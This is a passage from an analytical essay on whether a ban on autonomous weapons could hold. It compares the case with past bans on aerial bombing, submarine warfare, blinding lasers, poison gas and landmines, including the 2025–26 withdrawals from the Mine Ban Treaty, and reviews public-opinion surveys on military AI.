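The most debatable number in the model is the payoff of 1 when both sides use the weapons. Ukraine has fewer soldiers than Russia, and the 2025 CSIS study describes replacing soldiers with machines as an existential necessity for Ukraine's armed forces. Ukraine might therefore prefer a war where both armies use autonomous weapons to one where neither does. If mutual use is worth 4 to Ukraine and mutual restraint 3, the threat of mutual use doesn't deter it from using the weapons, and no value of *d* makes restraint hold.

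In a New York Times profile that Dnes.bg's *Настъпват роботите-убийци* carries in Bulgarian, Fedorov also calls autonomous weapons "the new nuclear weapons" and says that countries that have them will be protected. The war is evidence against this, since Russia and Ukraine have both tested such weapons and still attack each other. Nuclear weapons deter because even a few can do damage that no government would accept, but a drone that finds its own target does about as much damage as one flown by a pilot.

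Bogosian makes a better case that autonomy could be stabilising. He accepts that machines react faster and so could start a fight sooner. But if a clash destroys only machines, governments can settle it with money, which they can't do for dead soldiers. He also expects armies to hand decisions to machines only once machines are at least as good as people at avoiding errors. His compensation argument is sound for a border that only machines patrol, but it applies equally to remotely piloted machines, which keep a person who can pause before firing back. His argument about errors is less convincing for an army at war, which may accept more errors in return for more strikes.

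Others say autonomy is unavoidable, whether or not it is good. Maksym Savanevskyi, who speaks for the Ukrainian drone company The Fourth Law, told LB.ua that nobody can stop the development of autonomy any more. Bogosian adds that arms control seems to work only when the weapons aren't vital to national security.

One reply is that a ban on machines selecting people doesn't have to stop development. Armies could keep guidance software, automatic defence against missiles and fibre-optic drones, which together relieve much of the pressure. Not every officer thinks the rest is vital. According to Dnes.bg, some Ukrainian commanders consider a rapid move to unmanned fighting detached from the reality of muddy trenches. But if an army without satellite links wants to hit crewed vehicles deep behind the front, guidance can't replace selection, and the strict ban would rule out those attacks.

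Some experts whom Kramer cites go further and argue that future weapons should be required to carry AI, because an artillery shell can't detect what it is about to hit. That is a good argument for software that breaks off an attack when a child appears, but a weapon can have such software without choosing its own targets.

### "None" against "some"

The economist Thomas Schelling gave a reason to prefer a categorical rule even if a graded one would be more sensible. In *Arms and Influence* (1966), he observed that enemies at war can rarely negotiate limits, so each has to guess which limit the other will respect, and they are most likely to converge on one that stands out. His example is poison gas, which the main armies in Europe did not use on the battlefield in the Second World War. A rule allowing some gas would have raised the questions of how much, where and against whom, which a rule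 of no gas avoided. He argued similarly that a small nuclear weapon might do no more damage than a large conventional attack, but that once somebody had used one, there would be no obvious place to stop.

The repeated game gives another reason to allow no autonomy rather than "appropriate" autonomy. If some autonomy is allowed, a state that suspects a breach has to establish how autonomous the attack was and then argue that it was too autonomous, which lengthens *k*, perhaps indefinitely. If none is allowed, the state can establish a breach by proving a single case.

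Schelling's argument is harder to apply to autonomy because there are many steps between a pilot who steers to the end and a drone that finds and attacks targets by itself. A rule of "none" therefore needs a definition of which step counts as autonomy. If it means no autonomy at all, the rule is simple, but both armies in Ukraine already break it every day with their guidance software, so it can't be the limit where enemies expect each other to stop.

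Under the strict ban, a drone that loses sight of its marked target may not search for it at all. Schelling's reasoning helps defend this rule against the brigade that wants its 50-metre search. The brigade is right that the search is nearly harmless, but if 50 metres is acceptable, there is no particular reason to refuse 100, or a kilometre. The line at losing sight may look arbitrary, but it is easier to recognise than any distance.

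Only the drone's owner can recognise a breach of the rule. Soldiers can tell when they have been attacked with gas, but they usually couldn't tell whether a machine had decided to kill them, so their government wouldn't know whether to respond. A categorical rule makes a breach easier to judge once the facts are known, but it doesn't make those facts easier to obtain.

An advantage of drawing the line between people and objects, as the ICRC does, is that neither side in Ukraine has openly accepted machines hunting people as normal. Where there is good evidence that machines selected targets, they were aimed at propane tanks, fuel storage and equipment. But outsiders will find it hard to tell whether an attack crossed the line, because attacks on objects also kill people, as they did in Zaporizhzhia. States may not wait for proof either. Small Wars Journal notes that disputed or even misunderstood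 claims have shaped military doctrine and purchases before anyone settled the facts. If Russian commanders believe Kokhanovskyy's account of Chasiv Yar, they may decide that Ukraine has already crossed the line, whether or not the test took place.

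## Learning from earlier weapon bans and from public opinion

States have often banned a weapon, or a way of using one, and armies then came under the same pressures that now affect drones. Some of these rules survived major wars, while others collapsed soon after one began. The rules on air attack, submarines, blinding lasers, poison gas and anti-personnel mines suggest some of the features that make a rule last.

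### Air attack and submarines

In 1899 governments meeting in The Hague agreed not to drop explosives from balloons or "by other new methods of a similar nature". Balloons were too inaccurate to be worth much to an army. An American delegate, Captain William Crozier, persuaded the conference to limit the ban to five years, arguing that a more accurate flying weapon might shorten battles and spare lives. When states renewed the ban in 1907, aircraft were becoming useful. France, Germany, Italy, Japan and Russia did not sign, and Italian airmen dropped bombs in Libya in 1911.

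Lawyers drafted fuller rules on aerial bombing in 1923, but states never adopted them. In September 1939 President Franklin Roosevelt asked the warring governments not to bomb civilians, and Britain, France and Germany agreed on condition that their enemies did the same. German aircraft bombed Warsaw that month. In August 1940 German crews hit London, apparently by mistake, and British bombers attacked Berlin the next night. People could see the damage from such raids but couldn't tell from it whether the crews had meant to hit civilians. The law today forbids attacks on civilians and the area bombing of cities, but it allows air forces to bomb military targets.

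The rule for submarines dates from a naval treaty of 1930 and a protocol of 1936, which Germany also accepted. A submarine could not sink a merchant ship without first putting the passengers and crew in a place of safety, unless the ship resisted or refused to stop. Obeying this was hard because a submarine has no room for another ship's crew and gives up its main protection when it surfaces. Survivors usually made a sinking public, but a captain could still claim he had mistaken the ship for a warship.

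A German submarine sank the liner *Athenia* on 3 September 1939, the day Britain entered the war, and the German government denied responsibility. Germany dropped its remaining restrictions on submarine attacks within a year. The United States had gone to war in 1917 largely because of German submarine attacks, yet it ordered unrestricted submarine warfare against Japan within hours of Pearl Harbor. The Nuremberg judges found that Admiral Karl Dönitz had broken the 1936 rules on submarine warfare, but did not count this towards his sentence, partly because the British and Americans had also sunk ships without warning. The rules remain formally in force.

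### Blinding lasers and poison gas

The CCW protocol of 1995 forbids laser weapons specifically designed to blind people permanently. More than 100 states have joined it, and there is no confirmed case of an army using such a weapon in war. The weapon would have had little military value, since a soldier with a rifle can already put an enemy out of action. The rule isn't especially easy to check, since an accuser would have to prove what the designers intended. A doctor can recognise a burnt retina, but a lawful laser for measuring distances can cause the same injury, and the protocol doesn't cover blinding that is only a side effect.

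The ICRC attributes the ban's success to the fact that nobody had yet fielded the weapon. But the balloon ban also came early, and it lapsed when aircraft became valuable. Banning a weapon early probably helps only if the weapon stays unimportant.

An 1899 declaration banned projectiles whose sole purpose was to spread poison gas, so in 1915 the German army released chlorine from cylinders instead. Gas killed roughly 90,000 people in the First World War. The Geneva Protocol of 1925 banned its use, although many states reserved the right to retaliate with it. A 1993 treaty also banned production and possession and set up inspections.

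Poison gas is moderately useful against soldiers with masks and devastating against people without them, and violations of the ban fit this pattern. Italy used gas in Ethiopia in the 1930s, Japan in China, Iraq against Iranians and its own Kurdish population in the 1980s, and Syria against rebel areas from 2013. Inspectors can often prove use from residues in soil or blood. The 1993 Chemical Weapons Convention now has 193 parties, and in 2023 the United States destroyed the last stockpile that any member had declared. The ban has survived many violations, but these were mostly against people who could not retaliate with gas.

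### The countries that left the mine ban

The Mine Ban Treaty of 1997, also called the Ottawa Convention, forbids its members to use, produce, stockpile or transfer anti-personnel mines, which explode when a person touches or approaches them. It doesn't cover anti-vehicle mines. Mines stay in the ground, so their use is fairly easy to detect, though it can be hard to prove who laid them. According to Human Rights Watch's *Landmines* (2026), 94 countries have finished destroying their stocks, more than 55 million mines in total. ReliefWeb, the UN's humanitarian information service, records that Finland destroyed the last of its one million mines in 2015 and that Poland destroyed the last of a similar number in 2016.

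On 18 March 2025 the defence ministers of Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania and Poland recommended leaving the landmine ban treaty. They said that threats to NATO members bordering Russia and Belarus had "significantly increased", and that their forces needed "flexibility and freedom of choice" (Liang, 2025, *Poland, Baltic States to Exit Landmine Ban Treaty*). Finland's prime minister made a similar statement in April. Withdrawal requires six months' notice and a full explanation. *Legality and Reality* (2026), a brief from the Estonian defence institute ICDS, and the mine-clearance charity MAG give most of the dates below.

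| Country | Notice to the UN | Exit in force | Stated reason | Plans |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania | 27 June 2025 | 27 December 2025 | Russia's war against Ukraine and the threat to the region | Lay mines on the border only if fighting starts |
| Finland | 10 July 2025 | 10 January 2026 | Growing threats to its security | Produce one million mines from 2028 |
| Poland | 20 August 2025 | 20 February 2026 | The growing threat from Russia | Acquire almost 15 million mines |

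Going by the production figures in The National's *Landmine casualties hit five-year high as refugees return to Syria* (2026), Finland plans to make as many mines as it destroyed, and Poland many times more. Abramson (2026), in *Countries Leave Mine Ban Treaty*, describes the withdrawals from the Mine Ban Treaty as the largest number from any humanitarian disarmament treaty.

Ukraine could not leave the treaty, because a member at war when its notice period runs out stays bound until the war ends. Instead, it told the UN in July 2025 that it was suspending the treaty. President Volodymyr Zelenskyy said that Russia had never joined and used mines "with extreme cynicism", as The Washington Times (2025) reported. His foreign ministry added that nobody could have foreseen such circumstances when Ukraine ratified the treaty in 2005. ICDS finds this argument hard to sustain, since the treaty exists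 to restrain the use of mines in war. In December 2025 the other members declared that the treaty "does not allow the suspension of its operation". Human Rights Watch reports that Ukraine has nevertheless made and used new mines, including some delivered by drone.

All five countries that left had joined by 2012, knowing that Russia was outside the treaty and had a huge stockpile, so Russia's refusal to join can't fully explain their exits. By the time they left, they thought they were more likely to need mines. ICDS notes that a Russian defensive line more than 800 kilometres long, with dense minefields, helped stop Ukraine's counteroffensive in 2023. The analysis on ReliefWeb calls the military advantages of mines marginal and expects them to harm civilians far more. Even if that is right, the five governments acted on their own estimate.

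The clause that bound Ukraine also gave its neighbours a reason to leave quickly, and according to ICDS, they left while they still lawfully could. Copying this clause into a treaty on autonomous weapons would make it harder for members to leave during a war, but the most threatened members might leave before one starts.

Most members have stayed, and some countries are still joining. Lebanon joined on 1 May 2026, in the middle of a conflict, bringing the membership to 162, according to Human Rights Watch's *Lebanon Joins Mine Ban Treaty* (2026). This shows that a country in conflict can still accept the ban, though Lebanon gave up less than Finland did, because it has never produced mines and its land is full of them. The total of 162 overstates how stable the ban is, because most members have no reason to expect an invasion, and the countries that left are among the few whose commitment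 has faced a serious test.

### How autonomous weapons compare

The scores in this table are rough judgements. The fourth column shows what a state would have to do to resume the forbidden practice.

| Rule | Military value | How easy a breach is to check | What it takes to resume | Record |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blinding lasers | Low | Hard, because intent matters | Building the weapon | No confirmed use in war |
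| Poison gas | Moderate, but high against people without masks | Fairly easy, from residues | New stocks, since the 1993 treaty | Mostly kept, with repeated breaches |
| Anti-personnel mines | Moderate, and higher for a country expecting invasion | Fairly easy, except for who laid them | Months or years of production | Five exits, and breaches by Ukraine |
| Submarine attacks without warning | Very high | Easy for the sinking, hard for the circumstances | An order | Collapsed within a year of war |
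| Air attack | Low in 1899, very high by 1939 | Easy for the damage, hard for intent | An order | Collapsed |
| Autonomous weapons that select people | Uncertain | Hard | A software update | No specific ban yet |
| Autonomous weapons that select crewed vehicles | High where radio links fail | Hard | A software update | No specific ban yet, and some are decades old |

Autonomous weapons resemble submarines and bombers more than they resemble lasers. The rules on submarines and bombing let states keep the weapons and restricted only their use, so a government could abandon the rules within hours. Finland, by contrast, will need years to replace the mines it destroyed, which gives other states time to respond. An army that had accepted a ban on machines selecting people as targets would need only new software to break it.

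Gas is an exception to this pattern. The major powers kept large stocks until the 1990s, but in the Second World War each side in Europe held back because it expected the other to retaliate in kind. That kind of restraint is harder to achieve with autonomous weapons, because a government often wouldn't know it had anything to retaliate for.

The uncertain entry for military value matters most. If guidance software already provides most of the benefit, weapons that select people as targets could stay as dispensable as blinding lasers. But if armies find that a drone searching a trench by itself wins battles, the ban would face the kind of pressure that destroyed the submarine rule.

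### Stigma or low military value

Scholars disagree about why some weapons go unused. *Too brutal for war* (Allison, Herzog and Sukin, 2026) traces the debate to Richard Price and Nina Tannenwald, who argued in 1996 that rational calculation alone can't explain why states have refrained from using nuclear and chemical arms. On their account, a taboo makes such weapons unacceptable even when they would work. Daryl Press, Scott Sagan and Benjamin Valentino later found little evidence of a nuclear taboo among the American public, whose support for a strike depended mostly on how effective it would be.

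Neither stigma nor low military value fully explains why some weapon bans hold and others fail. Submarine attacks on passenger ships caused enormous public anger in 1915, but that anger did not preserve the rule against them once the attacks became valuable enough. Low value can't explain why armies that had gas and expected some advantage from it held back, although fear of retaliation might. Mines fit a mixed account, in which stigma makes governments reluctant to use a weapon but a serious enough threat overcomes that reluctance.

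Explaining a ban's success or failure by the weapon's military value can also easily become circular, because people judge in hindsight how useful the weapon was by whether the ban lasted. Stigma can even lower a weapon's measured value, since armies that stop developing it never find out what it could have done. A fair test would need an estimate of military value made before anyone knew how the ban would turn out.

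Five cases are too few for such a test anyway. Even four factors, each rated only high or low, would give 16 possible combinations, and five cases could cover at most five of them. The list also includes only famous cases that somebody chose to write about. It leaves out rules that few people remember, such as a church council's 1139 ban on using crossbows against Christians, and weapons that states never tried to ban. The result also depends on when one looks. In 2012, when Finland joined, the mine ban looked like a growing success.

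### Whether people feel a stigma

Americans seem to judge weapons by type as well as by results. In January 2023, Allison and colleagues asked 1,046 American adults about military strikes, randomly varying the weapon, the expected civilian deaths and the chance of success. Civilian deaths mattered most, but respondents also preferred cyberattacks to conventional strikes, and conventional strikes to cluster munitions, followed by chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. They often supported a strike with a more acceptable weapon over one that was more effective or killed fewer people. The experiment did not include autonomous weapons, so it doesn't show whether they carry a similar stigma.

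Simple polls suggest that the public may oppose autonomous weapons. In 2013, 55% of 1,000 Americans opposed them, according to openDemocracy's *How scared are people of killer robots and why does it matter*. In December 2018, an Ipsos poll commissioned by the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots found 61% opposed and 22% in favour across 26 countries (Human Rights Watch, 2019).

*Beyond Killer Robots* (Jungherr, Schlude and Rauchfleisch, May 2026) reports a more detailed survey. In January 2026, Ipsos questioned 9,000 people, 1,000 each in China, Finland, France, Germany, Italy, Spain, Taiwan, the United Kingdom and the United States. Respondents rated from 1 to 7 how appropriate six military uses of AI were. Three were non-lethal, such as finding supply routes in satellite images. The other three were identifying targets for air strikes, suggesting attacks during combat, and running a defence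 system that detects and destroys enemy units without human intervention.

The defence system was rated lowest of the six in every country, but its average rating fell below the midpoint of 4 only in the United Kingdom, where it was 3.89.

The survey also measured principled opposition, such as the belief that machines should never make life-and-death decisions without human control. People who scored a point higher on this measure supported the six uses about as much as others did (a difference of −0.01 points). Support was 0.45 points higher for each additional point of belief in AI's benefits to society, and 0.17 points higher for each additional point of approval of military force. People who saw greater risks in AI were also slightly more supportive, perhaps because they didn't want their own country to go without it.

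Opposition in principle mattered more when Jungherr and colleagues looked at the autonomous system alone. On a common scale, its coefficient was −0.17, compared with 0.74 for belief in AI's benefits. These are correlations, and they concern a system described as defensive. Jungherr and colleagues expect an offensive weapon to provoke a stronger moral objection. Still, the objection looks narrower and weaker than a taboo. The two surveys asked different questions, so they can't reliably show whether opinion has softened since 2018.

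### What changes people's minds

In an experiment published in 2016, the political scientist Michael Horowitz told some Americans that autonomous weapons would protect US troops or work better than the alternatives. Support was higher among them than among people who weren't given such information, of whom 48% opposed the weapons and 38% supported them. Charli Carpenter, who had run the 2013 survey, objected in Duck of Minerva's *How Not to Measure the Public Conscience* (2016) that he had suggested advantages but no dangers, such as civilian deaths or a robot going out of control. She thinks researchers can measure conscience better by asking a neutral question and then asking people to explain their answers.

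Horowitz (2016), in *Building social science knowledge on public attitudes and autonomous weapons*, replied that he was testing how firm the opposition was, not measuring conscience. Most people know little about these weapons, and politicians will give them reasons for and against. Carpenter has the better argument about what people believe now, which matters because the Martens Clause refers to the public conscience. Horowitz's method is more useful for predicting whether a ban would keep its support during a war, because governments will certainly say that the weapons save soldiers' lives.

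Supporters of autonomous weapons will also say that the enemy is building them. In *AI on the Battlefield?*, DiGiuseppe, Paula and Rommel (2025) studied 2,500 Americans and found that support for these weapons rose when people learned that rivals or allies were already developing them, but support for international cooperation to limit them did not change. Someone can want the weapon because a rival is building it and still prefer that neither side had it.

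Accuracy may matter even more. In the 2022 experiment *Algorithmic Aversion?*, 999 Americans read about a strike on insurgents in Nigeria and chose between a remotely controlled drone and an autonomous one. With no information about errors, only 7% chose the autonomous drone. Telling people that both drones were equally likely to mistake civilians for insurgents doubled the odds of choosing it. Telling them that the autonomous drone was slightly less likely to make this mistake raised those doubled odds about tenfold. These ratios imply that the share choosing it rose from 7% to roughly 13%, and then to 60%. Assuring people that officers would be held accountable made no measurable difference, and evidence that concern for dignity affected the choice was limited.

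A later experiment found that people in the United States, Brazil, Germany and China responded similarly to the risk of errors, according to Peace Research Center Prague's *Does the public support the usage of autonomous weapons?*. It made no significant difference whether the enemy was a terrorist group or an aggressive state. So much of the campaigners' public support seems to depend on the belief that machines make more mistakes, and it could shrink as the machines improve, although campaigners can still argue from dignity.

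Some opposition would probably remain. *Morally Opposed?* (Horowitz and Maxey, 2020) found in two waves of an American election study that moral concerns about these weapons persist alongside doubts about whether they work. In the Nigerian scenario, too, few additional people favored the autonomous drone when it was much more accurate than its rival instead of slightly more accurate.

### What surveys can predict about governments

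Public opinion has some influence on decision-makers. Allison and colleagues cite experiments in which senior politicians changed their views on international issues after seeing poll results, and in which public resistance made military officers warier of recommending force. Surveys are probably most informative when a democracy is deciding in peacetime whether to join a treaty.

Governments can also influence public opinion about weapons. When the Biden administration sent cluster munitions to Ukraine in 2023, a plurality of Democrats came to support the decision and a majority of Republicans opposed it, although both parties had initially favoured arming Ukraine. Many people apparently judged the weapon by who was sending it. A government that wanted autonomous weapons could expect some of its own voters to support them.

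Majority opinion doesn't reliably determine policy either. Most Americans in the 2013 survey opposed autonomous weapons, but their government now votes against UN resolutions on them. The 2026 survey left out Russia, Ukraine and Israel, whose governments are among those most likely to use the weapons.

Surveys may also understate how quickly policy can change where people feel threatened. Finns who distrusted Russia more were only slightly more favourable to military AI. Support differed by 0.05 points for each point of trust, or about 0.3 points between the most and the least trusting. Yet Finland's withdrawal from the mine ban took effect about nine months after its government announced it, a faster change in weapons policy than such small differences would suggest.
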